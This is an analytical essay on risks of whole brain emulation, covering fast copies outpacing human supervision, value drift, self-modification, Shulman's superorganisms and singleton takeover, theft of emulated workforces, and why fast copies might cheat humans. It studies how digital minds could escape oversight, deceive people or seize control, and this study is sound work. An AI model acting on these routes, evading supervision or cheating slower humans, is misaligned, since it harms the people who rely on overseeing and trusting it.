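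Small leads could also become large. Sotala points out that a mind running 10% faster than an equally skilled rival gains more than an extra month every year. If the advantage stays fixed, the lead reaches one year after ten. It grows much faster if the mind can use its lead to become faster still. In what Sotala calls a speed explosion, fast researchers design faster computers, move onto them, and design the next generation in less time. Suppose each doubling of speed takes two subjective years of research. The first doubling would take two clock years, the second one year, and the third six months, and the entire infinite series would finish within four years.

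Sotala notes that the time needed to build the computers could stop this. If each generation also takes a year to manufacture, successive doublings take three years, two years, eighteen months and fifteen months, and never less than a year. The emulation's speed would still double almost every year, which is alarming, but people would have years to see it happening.

They might not use those years well. Sotala warns that digital minds could remain fairly weak for a long time and then suddenly become much more powerful through a breakthrough in hardware or software. An institution might learn to supervise an emulation at k = 5 and reasonably conclude that it could trust her. New chips could then run the same program at k = 1,000. The upgrade would not change her character, but the supervision that had kept her mistakes small would no longer work.

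### The case for a fast and careful team

The same arithmetic can support the opposite conclusion. Salamon considers an arms race in which competitors neglect safety because they are afraid of losing. She says the United States was four years ahead of the next country to build a nuclear bomb. If the leader in a race to build advanced AI also had a four-year lead, and was first to have emulations and enough hardware to run them 1,000 times faster than people, the emulations would have 4,000 years to design safety measures. At 100 times human speed they would have 400 years, and at 5 times only 20.

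She adds that emulations might be more cautious than people. They could expect to live indefinitely, so they would have more to lose, and they would already have seen one radical technological change. Computers would also seem slower to them, and since emulations would speed up as hardware improved, they could keep track of the AI programs they were testing.

This argument assumes that the team is trustworthy at the start and remains so, and that people can solve the safety problem if they think about it for long enough. Vinge doubted that a thousand years of thinking would give a dog any human insight, and some problems may be as far beyond people as human problems are beyond dogs. But many engineering failures happen because people had no time to check their work, and a fast team could check everything.

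### Waiting for experiments and for other people

Both arguments assume that most of the work gets faster when the mind does. Sotala cites Amdahl's law, a formula for how much faster a computer program runs when only part of it can use extra processors. The same formula applies to a project in which only the thinking speeds up. Let f be the share of the project's time that ordinary people would spend thinking. If the thinking becomes k times faster, the whole project becomes 1/((1 − f) + f/k) times faster. At k = 1,000 the results are as follows.

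| Share of the work that speeds up (f) | Speedup of the whole project | Value of a four-year lead |
|---|---|---|
| 50% | 2 times | 8 years |
| 90% | 9.9 times | 40 years |
| 99% | 91 times | 364 years |
| 99.9% | 500 times | 2,000 years |

If only a thousandth of the work has to happen at ordinary speed, Salamon's 4,000-year lead shrinks to 2,000 years. If a tenth does, it shrinks to 40 years, and raising k to 10,000 would add only a few months. The formula is somewhat too pessimistic, because a researcher waiting for one result can think about something else, but it is still a better guide than multiplying four by a thousand.

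The value of f depends on the task. Proving a theorem is almost all thinking, while testing a drug also requires waiting for cells to grow and patients to recover, which faster thinking can't speed up. Research on AI safety falls in between, and the slow computers that Salamon counts as an advantage would be a serious obstacle here. If training an experimental AI takes a month, an emulation at k = 1,000 experiences the wait for the result as 83 years.

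A dangerous emulation would face the same delays in anything that involved building factories or moving goods, but it might face fewer in breaking into other people's computers. A machine that responds in a tenth of a second would seem to the emulation to take less than two minutes, which is slow but bearable. So speed may help an attacker who works through computer networks more than it helps a team that has to test its safety measures in the physical world. The difference is smaller if the team is using its time to find and repair weaknesses in the same networks.

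A fast emulation who needs money, permission or information from humans would have to wait for them. A team of emulations running at the same speed would be more practical than a lone genius, because they could argue over each other's work and keep one another company, and solitude might harm a lone emulation. But the humans who are supposed to benefit could not read 4,000 years of research, or even 40, in the time available, so they would eventually have to accept some of the team's conclusions without checking them.

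If minds wear out after roughly a subjective century, as Hanson suggests, 4,000 years of work would require about 40 generations of researchers, each starting from a fresh scan or an old backup. Each generation would have to learn from documents what the previous one had discovered. Without those handovers, the team would need people who could remain competent and decent for far longer than anyone has ever lived.

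### How a long life could change someone's values

At k = 1,000, a woman who starts work on 1 June will have lived another 82 years by 1 July. Her colleagues may still think of her as the person they hired a month ago. Value drift, a change in what a mind cares about, could therefore happen faster than anyone around her expects.

Personality already changes more over an ordinary life than people tend to think. *Personality traits are less stable than people think* (Wright, Krämer and colleagues, 2026) combined eight long-running surveys of 166,971 people in the United States, Germany, Australia and the Netherlands. It examined the five broad traits psychologists use to describe personality, which include agreeableness and conscientiousness. Between adolescence and old age, average levels of these traits changed about as much as life satisfaction, health, income and self-esteem, and often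 more. But when the researchers asked 887 Americans how much various things change over a lifetime, the respondents rated personality as changing less than almost everything else.

These are population averages, so they could hide larger changes in individuals who moved in opposite directions. They also describe traits rather than values, and someone can become less agreeable without caring less about justice. The people surveyed had ageing bodies and ordinary human lives, and a fast copy would have neither. 80,000 Hours doubts that human motives would necessarily survive in a digital environment so different from the one people are used to.

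A volunteer also can't easily predict how she will change. In *Cultural Asymmetry Between Perceptions of Past and Future Personal Change*, British participants expected their personalities and basic values to change less in the future than they remembered them changing over an equal period in the past. Chinese participants expected about as much change as they remembered. The study compared memories with expectations, so it can't show which group was more accurate. According to *Perceptions of values over time and why they matter*, the changes people perceive can differ substantially from the real ones. A volunteer's sincere promise to care about the same things in a hundred years is therefore weak evidence that she will.

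There is no evidence for longer periods. Vinge expected a mind of fixed capacity to resemble a repeating tape loop after a few thousand years. He thought it would have to grow to avoid this, and he wondered how much fellow-feeling the larger mind could have with the person it used to be. At k = 1,000, a mind would live through 4,000 subjective years during Salamon's four-year lead.

Backups could prevent drift by returning the emulation to an earlier state, but she would lose everything she had learned since then. They could also preserve bad values. Salamon notes that a government could use resets to keep people's goals the way it wanted them. Who decides when to restore the backup may therefore matter more than psychology in determining whether an emulation's values change too much or too little.

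A common reply is that drift is nothing to fear, because people usually approve of how they have changed. A woman of 50 rarely wishes she still held the opinions she had at 20, and she can often explain what she has learned since. If a century of experience makes an emulation wiser, forcing her to keep her old values would be a mistake.

But she judges the change by the values she has now. Someone who has become crueller may also approve, and regard her earlier kindness as naive. Her approval would be better evidence if her earlier self, after hearing the reasons, agreed. Emulation makes that test possible, since someone could start a backup of the younger woman and let her question the older one. The test would not settle every case, because the older woman would have decades more practice at arguing, and the younger one might reject a real improvement out of a prejudice she had not yet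 outgrown.

### Changing one's own mind on purpose

Self-modification could produce the same drift much faster. In Scott Alexander's *Schelling fences on slippery slopes*, for example, Gandhi would refuse a pill that turned him into a murderer, even for a million dollars. But he accepts a million dollars to take a pill that makes him only 1% less reluctant to kill, because he could give the money to charity and would still be extremely unlikely to hurt anyone.

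Suppose a man is willing to let his reluctance fall to 95% of its original level but no further. Once he is at 95%, he is comfortable with falling to 90%. Twenty such steps take him to zero, which would have horrified him at the start, even though he approved of each step when he took it. *Schelling Shifts During AI Self-Modification* applies the idea to AI that repeatedly improves itself. The agent fails to foresee that changing a value now will make its next version more willing to change the same value again.

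An emulation might take these steps for sensible reasons. She could reduce her distress at other people's suffering because it distracted her from helping them, and then find that a little less distress would make her even more productive. Sotala suggests testing each change on copies first, or trying to prove that the change leaves the mind's goals intact. Nobody knows how to write such a proof for a human brain, and a test that lasted a few subjective months could miss effects that took decades to appear.

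Alexander suggests that Gandhi choose a limit in advance and set a penalty for crossing it. He could give his most valuable possessions to a friend, with instructions to destroy them if he took more than five pills. A fast emulation could do something similar by giving a human the only key to her editing software. The human's slowness wouldn't matter, since no edit could happen without the key. But she would have to hand over the key while she still wanted the limit, and have no way to bypass it later.

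Competition would make such limits hard to keep. Jaan Tallinn, a Skype co-founder who funds work on AI risk, suggested that some highly capable emulations might no longer be quite human, because giving up part of their humanity had brought some other advantage (reported in Wiley 2019, *Whole Brain Emulation & AI Safety*). If an edit that reduced sympathy or doubt made emulations better at their jobs, an emulation who refused it could be replaced by one who accepted it.

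## What many copies of one person could do together

An employer who has trained one emulation can copy it to get a million trained workers. In *The Age of Em*, Hanson expects emulations to displace humans in most jobs once copies are cheap. The copies would probably come from very few people. *Replication Ethics* (2017) notes that scanning a brain is likely to take far more resources than copying the emulation, so a thousand copies of one person would cost less than emulations of a thousand people.

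Shulman (2010), in *Whole Brain Emulation and the Evolution of Superorganisms*, argued that competition would push copies of one person to form superorganisms, groups of related emulations whose members will accept deletion for the group's shared aims. He thought these groups could override human values more easily than self-interested copies could, but might also solve trust problems that human governments cannot.

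### How competition would favour superorganisms

The argument starts with Shulman's scheme for replacing a tired copy with a rested one. Imagine a translator who sleeps eight hours a day and averages 60% of her best pace over the other sixteen. The computer running her produces the equivalent of 9.6 hours of her best work each day. If its owner instead ran a copy of her at her best for an hour, deleted it and started a fresh one, the computer would produce 24 hours' worth, or 2.5 times as much, but the owner would delete 24 copies a day on each computer. Shulman expected a similar gain, perhaps severalfold, for any task that takes less than about an hour. For a longer job, the translator could first read the whole book, and the owner could then save her again and give each chapter to a copy that had just read the book.

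Deletion would also make training more effective. An owner could teach thousands of copies in different ways, keep the best one as the template for the next round, and delete the rest to free their hardware. Because the copies start identical, any consistent difference in their results must come from the teaching. The owner could also test edits to the brain model. Shulman expected most edits to leave the copy impaired or mentally ill, but a few might help. Improvements in training can build on one another, while running copies at their best raises output only once. Some improvements would work only on the brain the owner had experimented on, so a lineage that started early could keep increasing its lead.

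Frequent deletion would also keep loyalties fixed. The owner could put copies through psychological tests and staged temptations, choose a saved version with the right motives, and delete each new copy of it before experience could change those motives.

Copying workers would push wages down. If hardware for an emulated accountant costs $10 an hour and her work sells for $50, anyone can make $40 an hour by starting another copy. Each new copy lowers the price of accountancy and adds to the demand for hardware, until her work sells for only what the hardware costs. In a perfectly competitive market, an emulation would earn just enough to keep running, which could be well below what a human needs to live on.

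At that point, a small advantage in productivity determines which lineages survive. Suppose hardware still costs $10 an hour, ordinary copies produce $10 of work in that time, and copies run at their best produce $12. The more productive lineage can bid the rent up to $11 and still profit, while the ordinary copies can no longer pay for their hardware. Lineages that accept deletion would therefore replace those that don't. They could also limit their own numbers when that was more profitable. A lineage that discovers a better training method will earn little from it if its members multiply until wages collapse, but members with shared aims could agree to stay scarce without needing patent law to restrain them.

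Governments could forbid all this, but Shulman expected international competition to undermine such bans. If two economies start at the same size, and one doubles twelve times in a year while the other doubles 10% more often, the second will be 2.3 times as large after one year and twelve times as large after three. At today's rate of about one doubling every 15 years, the same 10% difference would take 180 years to produce a 2.3-fold lead.

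The speed of growth is therefore crucial, but the evidence for it is thin. Econlib (2008) quotes an estimate by Hanson, who extrapolated from the jumps in growth that came with farming and industry. He estimated that a third such jump would make growth 60 to 250 times faster, and concluded that the economy would double in a week to a month. Dividing a doubling time of 15 years by those factors gives three weeks to three months. Either would be extraordinary, but the estimate rests on only two past jumps.

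### The war example

Shulman imagines two powers with weapons of mass destruction. A surprise attack by either would destroy the other, but the retaliation would kill 90% of the attacker's inhabitants. In a society of individuals who care about their own survival, that 90% chance of death should deter the attack. For a superorganism, losing 90% of its members would be no worse than the deletions it carries out every day. It could use the spoils of war to build new hardware and fill it with copies.

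But even if its copies are willing to die, the superorganism would need time to recover from heavy losses. Growing back from 10% of its former size takes 3.3 doublings, or a little over three months if its hardware doubles every month and about 50 years at the growth rate of today's economy. A third power could attack while it was weak. It might also care about things it could not rebuild, which an enemy could threaten instead.

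The contrast with individuals is also less sharp than the example suggests, because self-interested emulations can have backups. An emulation killed in the war might lose only a day's memories if she had a recent backup in a safe place and someone restored her afterwards. Emulations like her could fear war less than humans do, even without belonging to a superorganism.

### Whether anyone would accept deletion

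Shulman thought some people already hold views that would lead them to accept deletion. The philosopher Derek Parfit argued that what matters in survival is psychological connection and continuity with a future person, rather than being the same individual. Someone who agrees might regard being deleted and replaced by last night's backup as no worse than waking after a party with no memory of it. Others might believe that deletion is death and still accept it for a cause, as soldiers do.

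A 2009 survey asked philosophers about a machine that destroys a person's body and builds an identical one elsewhere. More than a third accepted or leaned towards the view that the person survives, and slightly fewer thought that she dies. As Shulman acknowledged, the question was about a person's own future, not about being deleted while a copy carries on. Opinions about an imaginary machine are also weak evidence of how anyone would behave ten minutes before being deleted.

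But the argument needs only one productive person who is willing, since the owner can copy her as often as he likes. He can test copies to find out whether she is really willing. Shulman adds that even a selfish person would have a reason to make her copies care about one another. If she is about to become two people and cares equally about both, she will do best if neither is willing to harm the other. Whether it would be wrong to delete copies who consent is a separate moral question.

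### Copies as inspectors and police

Shulman's hopeful case relies on the same abilities. He takes from Bostrom two ways emulation could ruin the future. A single power with bad values might take control, or unrestrained competition might gradually eliminate things such as happiness and humour because they don't help anyone compete. Superorganisms make the first danger worse, but they could reduce the second by enforcing limits on competition.

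A government could staff its police, army and civil service with copies of one trusted person, replacing each copy before its views changed. It could have as many of these officials as it has other residents. Shulman notes that such a force could protect a liberal constitution or maintain a permanent tyranny. Salamon makes a similar point with the Panopticon, a prison designed so that every inmate can be observed. By testing and restarting the same person many times, designers could fit her into a role and predict her conduct far better than any institution can now, although moral objections might stop them.

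The most original part of his case concerns treaties. Two governments that distrust each other could each contribute copies of their own trusted person to a joint inspection team. The team would run inside a program that had publicly readable code and protected its members from tampering. Every inspector would see the same information and could raise the alarm independently. Their messages would be short and public, leaving little room for hidden codes, and regular resets would erase what they had learned. A country could then open its weapons sites to inspection without revealing its military secrets. Bostrom and Shulman (2023) extend the idea to privately owned computers in *Propositions Concerning Digital Minds and Society*. A digital inspector could search these computers for evidence of crime and then discard its memories.

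Human inspectors can't forget on command, so this would be an advance over human inspection. It could also let competing lineages agree to ban edits that raise output at the risk of madness. Shulman suggests that enough of these agreements could join many superorganisms into a singleton, Bostrom's term for a single highest authority in the world.

However, identical inspectors share the same weaknesses, so a forged document that deceives one will probably deceive them all, and it will work again after a reset. Mixed teams help, because the forgery then has to deceive two different people. But if a government stole a copy of the other side's inspector, it could test lies on her thousands of times until it found one that worked. Shulman recommends repeated testing to establish loyalty, but it would be just as useful for undermining it.

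### Hanson's reply

In Overcoming Bias' *Shulman On Superorgs*, Hanson accepts that creatures with shared values can coordinate better, but thinks that the benefit may be small and the drawbacks large. His reply most weakens the inference from productive groups of copies to a single world power, and does much less to weaken the claim that some people would accept deletion.

Hanson argues that property rights, contracts and trade could secure most of the same gains. Farmers who couldn't grow enough food have long faced starvation, and more efficient farmers have often displaced them, though none belonged to a superorganism. Before being copied, an emulation could agree that each copy would start with certain resources and end when it could no longer pay to run. This would favour people who accept such terms peacefully, but Hanson thinks it would require much less selection than devotion to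 a group would.

If he is right, copies could be short-lived and poor without being especially loyal to one another. But an agreement to be deleted is hard to enforce by ordinary means. The threat of damages may stop a builder from breaking a contract, but it won't deter a copy in her last ten minutes, because she has nothing to lose. Whoever controls the hardware would have to switch her off whether or not she still agreed. A superorganism would have a modest advantage over copies bound by contracts, because it would not need to guard against its own members in this way.

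The economist Bryan Caplan doubts that employers would bother with contracts. He argues in Econlib (2016) that humans would at first choose which brains to copy and the conditions in which the copies woke up. Without moral or legal barriers, employers could select docile people and enslave their copies. Hanson agrees that emulations would need property rights to protect them from theft and enslavement, and says that once such a system existed, extending it to copies of the same person would cost little. That is plausible, but it assumes that somebody has already created the system and will enforce it for the copies.

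Hanson's objection about innovation is a reason to expect a smaller productivity gain. If one central emulation makes only brief copies of itself, most of what they learn disappears with them. If the copies last long enough to specialise, there may be no easy way to combine a surgeon's experience and an engineer's in one mind, and the version that is best on average may be worse at each job than a specialist. A superorganism could keep a saved specialist for every job, but it would have to check each one's loyalty. These problems don't affect short tasks, such as a translator working for an hour from a book she has just read, so the gain from those tasks remains.

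He also doubts that anyone could increase loyalty without a tradeoff. Genetic and cultural evolution have long adapted people to loyal teams, so making people more loyal would probably weaken something else, such as mental agility. This argument seems weaker than his point about innovation, because human evolution had almost no opportunity to adapt people to life among exact copies of themselves. There may be improvements with little downside that evolution hasn't produced.

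Another dispute is whether values are separate from the rest of a mind. Hanson thinks that Shulman imagines them as a small file that every part of a large system can easily store. If values instead depend on everything a mind has learned, copies doing different work will come to want different things, and finding and correcting the differences could take a lot of work. This problem arises for copies that run long enough to diverge. A brief copy inherits the whole mind, including its values, so nobody has to separate them. It is therefore too strong to say, as one reader thought in a LessWrong discussion, *Robin Hanson on Carl Shulman's recent paper*, that if values do depend on the rest of the mind, this alone would undermine Shulman's argument.

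History supports Hanson's view of larger groups. Values are usually more unified in a single brain than in a family, and in a firm than in a nation. Even people who want exactly the same thing can coordinate badly. He concludes that groups of emulations might be somewhat larger than today's organisations, and that all the workers in one occupation might be copies of the same highly trained person. But he finds nothing in the argument that leads to a group covering the whole civilisation.

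Shulman answers that frequent resets prevent the divergence that usually breaks up large groups, though they also cause the loss of learning that Hanson describes. He also argues that one country could gain control through faster growth, even if the rest of the world didn't share its values. Hanson's own views give this second argument some support. Issawiki's *Discontinuities in usefulness of whole brain emulation technology* quotes a debate in which he agreed that an emulation's performance would improve sharply once the technology crossed a threshold, producing "a centralized economic shock". Whoever crossed it first might gain a large lead in growth, but that would not necessarily give them permanent control.

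In the LessWrong discussion, a reader objected that distant parts of a large group need not develop independently, because information is easy to send and travels fast. Even at k = 1,000, a message from London to Sydney would seem to take less than two minutes. Differences in work are therefore more likely than distance to divide a superorganism on Earth. Another suggestion was that a world competition authority could break up any group that grew too large. Shulman answered that such an authority would itself be a singleton. He also said that he didn't expect emulations to come first, and that the paper explored what might follow if they did.

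### When a thief can steal a population

*Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?* (Eckersley and Sandberg, 2014) argues that how dangerous emulations would be depends strongly on computer security, and in particular on whether owners could enforce their property rights in CPU cycles, the basic steps of a processor's work. Emulation looks comparatively safe if they could, but is more likely to upset the balance between states if cycles are easy to steal.

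Two countries might each run a million emulations on a million computers. If the computers are secure, a country that wants to double its workforce has to build or buy another million computers. Its rivals will probably notice, and they have time to respond. If the computers are insecure, one country's hackers can delete the other's emulations overnight and run copies of their own country's emulations on those computers, which gives the attacker two million workers and leaves the victim with none.

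Bostrom and Shulman point out that a conqueror who replaces a country's digital population can take over its production, whereas massacring a human population destroys it. Each government would know that its rival could gain by attacking first, so even one that wanted peace would have a reason to strike. A superorganism could exploit a victory especially well, since it could fill the captured machines with workers it already trusted.

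One of the paper's scenarios is titled "The Attacker Always Wins", according to *Link; Is Brain Emulation Dangerous?*, a forum discussion of the paper. A participant adds that if highly capable non-human AI came first, it would probably find emulations fairly easy to hack or enslave. The security of emulations would then depend on the abilities of the best AI attackers as well as on human enemies.

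Unlike the theft of a computer, the theft of a copy may go unnoticed, because the victim keeps the original. The thief could make the copy work without pay, search her memories for passwords, or study her to find out how to deceive her relatives. Bostrom and Shulman therefore compare such software piracy to kidnapping and human trafficking. A theft could also ruin people who were not themselves stolen. A group of copies might earn its living from a rare skill, which would become worthless if a thief could run unlimited copies. If most of a country's wealth consisted of such skills, a single theft could destroy that wealth.

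Eckersley and Sandberg's advice on secrecy also depends on whether the computers that run emulations can be kept secure. If they can, Eckersley and Sandberg think open research would be safer, because outsiders could look for flaws in the code and a secret project would find it harder to gain a long lead. If serious insecurity is unavoidable, openness may be more dangerous, because publishing the methods would help thieves run stolen minds and let more people use emulation as a weapon. The paper tentatively favours open science and open-source software, because it finds some reasons to think that good security is achievable. Its model leaves out a risk raised in *A case that whole brain emulation research is net harmful*, which is that emulation research could also give AI developers dangerous capabilities.

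The two authors also think that emulation would probably be safer if it came sooner, because slower processors would make its effects more gradual. They are less confident that it would help to scan brains before neuroscientists fully understand them. With early scanning, many scans might be ready when the first emulation worked, so the initial population would be larger and one person's copies would be less likely to dominate it. But each scan would be expensive, and investors could save money by copying the first person who proved useful.

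### What depends on cheap copies and what depends on speed

*Will whole brain emulation matter for the AI transition* estimates that even an emulation at k = 5 would cost $8,000 per hour of its own time, about 40 times as much as a human professional. Such prices would affect each of the arguments very differently.

| Conclusion | Does it need cheap copies? | Does it need high speed? | If copies stay expensive |
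|---|---|---|---|
| Wages fall below human subsistence | Yes | No | Fails, because humans cost less |
| Copies run at their best outcompete ordinary copies | No | No | Holds among emulations, but humans still undercut both |
| Joint teams enforce a treaty | No, a few copies are enough | No | Holds for small teams |
| One official watches every two residents | Yes | No | Fails |
| Hackers seize a whole workforce | Yes | No | Fails at scale, though stealing one valuable mind could still pay |
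| A country recovers from 90% losses in months | Yes | Only if research limits how fast it can build hardware | Fails |
| One country outgrows all others within a few years | Yes | Probably, if growth depends on rapid invention | Fails |

Running one emulation would take about 20,000 GPUs. Ten emulated treaty inspectors working around the clock at $40,000 an hour each would cost $3.5 billion a year, which a large country could afford if they prevented a war. Using five million emulated officials to watch a country of ten million people would take 100 billion GPUs. The hardware requirement would also make it harder to hide the theft of an emulation, since the thief would need about 20,000 GPUs to run her.

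High speed matters most when people have to react. Bostrom and Shulman warn that if wars, revolutions and seizures of property continued at their usual intervals but on digital timescales, a human would have to survive an implausible number of them. At k = 1,000, one upheaval every 50 subjective years would mean 20 every calendar year. Limiting the speed of emulations would not remove the dangers of copying, because even at k = 1, cheap copying could lower wages and one person's copies could fill a police force.

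High prices might not last either. If the cost of running an emulation halved every two years, $8,000 an hour would fall to $200 in about 11 years and to $10 in about 19. People would have that time to change their laws and secure their computers. If emulation arrived only after hardware had already become that cheap, millions more copies could follow the first working one almost immediately.

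## Why humans are altruistic and whether the reasons would hold for a fast copy

Trusting an upload means relying on the kindness that evolution and upbringing gave the original person. Biologists explain that kindness in four main ways. People helped relatives, who shared their genes, and others who were likely to return the favour. They also cared about their reputations and feared punishment, and groups of helpers may have outlasted groups of cheats. Each of these would give fast copies stronger reasons to help one another than to help humans.

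Altruism needs explaining because natural selection seems to work against it. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Biological Altruism* gives the example of vervet monkeys, some of which call out when they see a predator. A monkey that stays silent is less likely to attract the predator, and it still benefits when others call. Silent monkeys should therefore leave more offspring until no callers are left, yet vervets still give alarm calls.

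A faithful copy of a person would start with that person's feelings for other people. But she would face new incentives from her first day, and selection among copies could later change her feelings too.

### Helping relatives

According to the biologist William Hamilton's theory of inclusive fitness, a gene can spread by making its carrier help relatives, because they are likely to carry the same gene. This happens when rB > C, where r is how closely the two are related, B is the number of extra offspring the recipient can expect, and C is the number the helper can expect to lose. The value of r is 0.5 for full siblings, 0.25 for half-siblings and 0.125 for cousins. If a woman has one fewer child because she helps her full sister, the sister has to raise more than two extra children for the behaviour to spread. A cousin would have to raise more than eight.

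Any two people share almost all their DNA, but r measures only how much more alike they are than two random members of the population, so it is about 0 for strangers. The encyclopedia's *Supplement to Morality and Evolutionary Biology* uses the same reasoning to explain why sterile worker bees spend their lives helping the queen reproduce. A gene that makes a worker do this can still spread through the queen's offspring.

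An emulation passes on a program rather than genes, so the rule can be applied by counting running copies instead of children and letting r measure how much likelier than average the recipient is to run the same program. For exact copies, r = 1. Suppose a copy gives up one hour of computer time so that another can gain 1.1 hours. Then rB is 1.1, which is more than the 1 hour given up, so selection favours the gift. Between siblings, r = 0.5 and rB would be only 0.55, so selection would oppose it. Selection could even favour a copy accepting deletion if that allowed two others to run. But humans don't run the program, so r between a copy and a human is near 0. If it were 0.001, the human would have to gain more than 1,000 hours for every hour the copy gave up for selection to favour the gift.

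The rule supports Shulman's argument that competition would favour copies who make sacrifices for their group. It also shows how such a group could fail. A copy edited to accept help but give none would look like the others and multiply at their expense. The copies would need to check that they were still the same, perhaps by comparing files.

### How people recognise their relatives

Hamilton's rule describes which behaviour spreads, not what people feel or calculate when they help relatives. As *Does Facial Resemblance Enhance Cooperation?* points out, people can reserve help for relatives only if they can tell who their relatives are. *Family ties* reports a consensus that humans and other primates recognise relatives mainly by association. For instance, a child who sees her mother caring for a baby can infer that the baby is her sibling.

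Gyuris, Kozma and colleagues (2020), in *Sibling Relations in Patchwork Families*, asked 196 people, mostly women, about their childhood relationships with full siblings, half-siblings and stepsiblings. Closer relatives had better relationships if they had lived apart, but genetic relatedness made no difference to the overall quality of the relationship between siblings who had lived together, although full siblings remembered more conflict. The study relied on memories, and almost none of the siblings who had lived together were stepsiblings, so the result for that group mostly compares full siblings with half-siblings.

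Growing up together may not be the only cue to kinship. Gyuris and colleagues describe research in a polygynous Mormon community that expected children to treat full and half-siblings alike. As adults, they still felt closer to their full siblings and gave them more help. However, full siblings in such a family share a mother, so the difference may come from having spent more time together.

A newly started copy would have her original's feelings about family. She would remember growing up with her brother and would probably still love him, even though he runs none of her program and their relatedness, r, is now near 0. She would have no childhood memories of the other copies. They would share her past and perhaps her face, but nobody knows whether that would make them feel like family to her.

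In the short run, human kin feeling gives an upload's relatives, at least, a reason to trust her. Selection would later work against that feeling, because a lineage that spent a tenth of its income on human relatives would have less money for hardware than one that spent nothing on them.

### Returning favours at different speeds

People also help those who are likely to help them back. Game theorists study this with the repeated prisoner's dilemma. Suppose an emulation and a human trade information every day, and each can be honest or cheat. If both are honest, each gets 3 points (the reward, R). If both cheat, each gets 1 (the punishment, P). If only one cheats, the cheater gets 5 (the temptation, T) and the honest partner gets 0 (the sucker's payoff, S).

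Cheating always pays more in a single meeting. Over many meetings it may not, because the partner can retaliate. Assume that each player is honest until the other cheats, and then cheats for ever. Let δ, the discount factor, be how much a player values a point at the next meeting compared with a point now. Staying honest is worth R + δR + δ²R and so on, which adds up to R/(1 − δ). Cheating is worth T now and P at every later meeting, or T + δP/(1 − δ). Honesty is at least as good when

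δ ≥ (T − R)/(T − P) = (5 − 3)/(5 − 1) = 0.5.

Suppose the emulation values a reward one subjective day away at 0.999 of its full worth and meets the human once per clock day. If it lives through k subjective days between meetings, its discount factor from one meeting to the next is 0.999^k.

| Speedup factor (k) | Subjective time between meetings | Discount factor | Value of staying honest | Value of cheating |
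|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 5 days | 0.995 | 601 | 204 |
| 693 | 1.9 years | 0.50 | 6.0 | 6.0 |
| 1,000 | 2.7 years | 0.37 | 4.7 | 5.6 |

When k is above about 693, the emulation does better by cheating the human. The human, who waits only one day between meetings, would still have a discount factor of 0.999 and so would do better by staying honest. Two emulations running at the same speed could meet every subjective day, so their discount factor would also be 0.999, however fast they ran. A fast mind could therefore cooperate reliably with minds running at its own speed but not with humans, even if its character hadn't changed.

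These numbers are only an illustration, and the threshold depends heavily on the assumptions:

- **Patience.** A daily factor of 0.999 means valuing a reward a year away at about 69% of its worth. At 0.9999, the threshold rises to about 6,900.
- **Frequency.** If they met every clock hour instead of every day, it would be about 16,600.
- **Forgiveness.** If the human retaliated only once and then forgave, honesty would need a discount factor of two thirds, and the threshold would fall to about 405.
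- **Waiting.** The emulation runs without a break. If it paused between meetings, it would experience no wait at all.
- **Motives.** The emulation cares only about its points, discounts them by subjective time and expects the meetings to go on indefinitely. A person who would be ashamed to cheat has another reason to be honest.

Copying creates a separate problem, because people usually have to recognise whom they are dealing with to repay help or retaliate. The encyclopedia's *Notes to Biological Altruism* says that reciprocity may evolve without this ability if each individual deals with only one or a few others in its lifetime. That exception would cover a human who worked with one copy for years, but someone who dealt with a call centre of a thousand identical copies would not know which one had cheated him.

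### Reputation and punishment

The customer could solve this by blaming the whole lineage for one copy's fraud. If all the copies lost business as a result, each would have a reason to stop the others from committing fraud. Reputation might work better for copies than for people, since the conduct of one unedited copy is good evidence about the rest. A stranger deciding whether to trust a new copy could look up how thousands of others had behaved.

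Reputation and punishment still depend on somebody noticing in time. If a human auditor takes a week to discover a fraud, a copy at k = 1,000 will have lived another 19 years, or its owner may have deleted it. On the discounting assumption used above, a $1,000 fine 19 years away would deter the copy about as much as an immediate fine of 91 cents. Humans could impose penalties at the copy's speed, for example by requiring a deposit that a program confiscates as soon as it detects fraud. But then they would have to rely on the program, or on other emulations, to decide what counted as fraud.

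### Competition between groups

Charles Darwin suggested that a tribe whose members were ready to sacrifice themselves for the common good would defeat most other tribes. But cheats within the tribe benefit from the sacrifices without making any. An invented example shows how helpers can still become more common. Each person has one child, plus up to two more depending on how many group members help, and helping reduces the helper's own total by 0.2.

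| | Helpers | Cheats | Helpers' children | Cheats' children |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Group A | 80 | 20 | 192 | 52 |
| Group B | 20 | 80 | 24 | 112 |
| Both groups | 100 | 100 | 216 | 164 |

Within each group, the helpers' share falls slightly, from 80% to 79% in A and from 20% to 18% in B. But because group A grows faster, the helpers' share of the whole population rises from 50% to 57%. This can't continue indefinitely unless people sometimes form new groups, since the cheats' share keeps rising inside each one.

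A group made up only of one person's unedited copies would have no cheats who could spread within it. Competition between groups would therefore favour the copies' devotion to each other much more strongly than it could favour such devotion among humans. Outsiders would benefit only if they helped the group compete.

Biologists dispute how much competition between groups contributed to human altruism, and when kin selection is the better explanation. *Contrasting views of kin selection assessed* (2014) reports Birch and Okasha's view that both sides are partly right and have sometimes misunderstood each other. The dispute matters less for copies, because both theories predict loyalty within a lineage and neither predicts much concern for anyone outside it.

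### Whether a more intelligent mind would be kinder

If these incentives weakened, a fast mind's intelligence might not be enough to make it good. Fox and Shulman (2010), in *Superintelligence does not imply benevolence*, consider three ways intelligence could lead to benevolence. An intelligent agent might see that helping people serves its own interests, acquire a lasting disposition to be kind, or come to value human welfare for its own sake. They argue that these routes are either insufficient or unlikely in a highly intelligent AI without deliberate design.

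Self-interest gives a fast copy reason to help humans only while they can reward help or punish harm. *Benevolence*, an entry in the LessWrong forum's wiki that Fox helped to write, limits this motive to agents of roughly equal power. Cannon (2010), in *Can non-benevolent super-intelligence persist?*, describes a talk in which Fox illustrated the point with how people treat animals, particularly horses. A horse can do useful work, but it can't punish an owner who no longer needs it. Cannon replies that the animal rights movement is gaining influence. That movement depends on people who already care about animals, so it is evidence that concern can protect the weak, but it does little to show that self-interest would.

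*What would power seeking misaligned AGI actually do* is more hopeful, predicting that even AI with the wrong goals would most likely cooperate with, avoid or ignore humans, because species and human groups with conflicting goals have often reached arrangements short of catastrophe. But rival human groups have often been close enough in strength to hurt each other. And an AI that ignored humans could still harm them by taking electricity they need.

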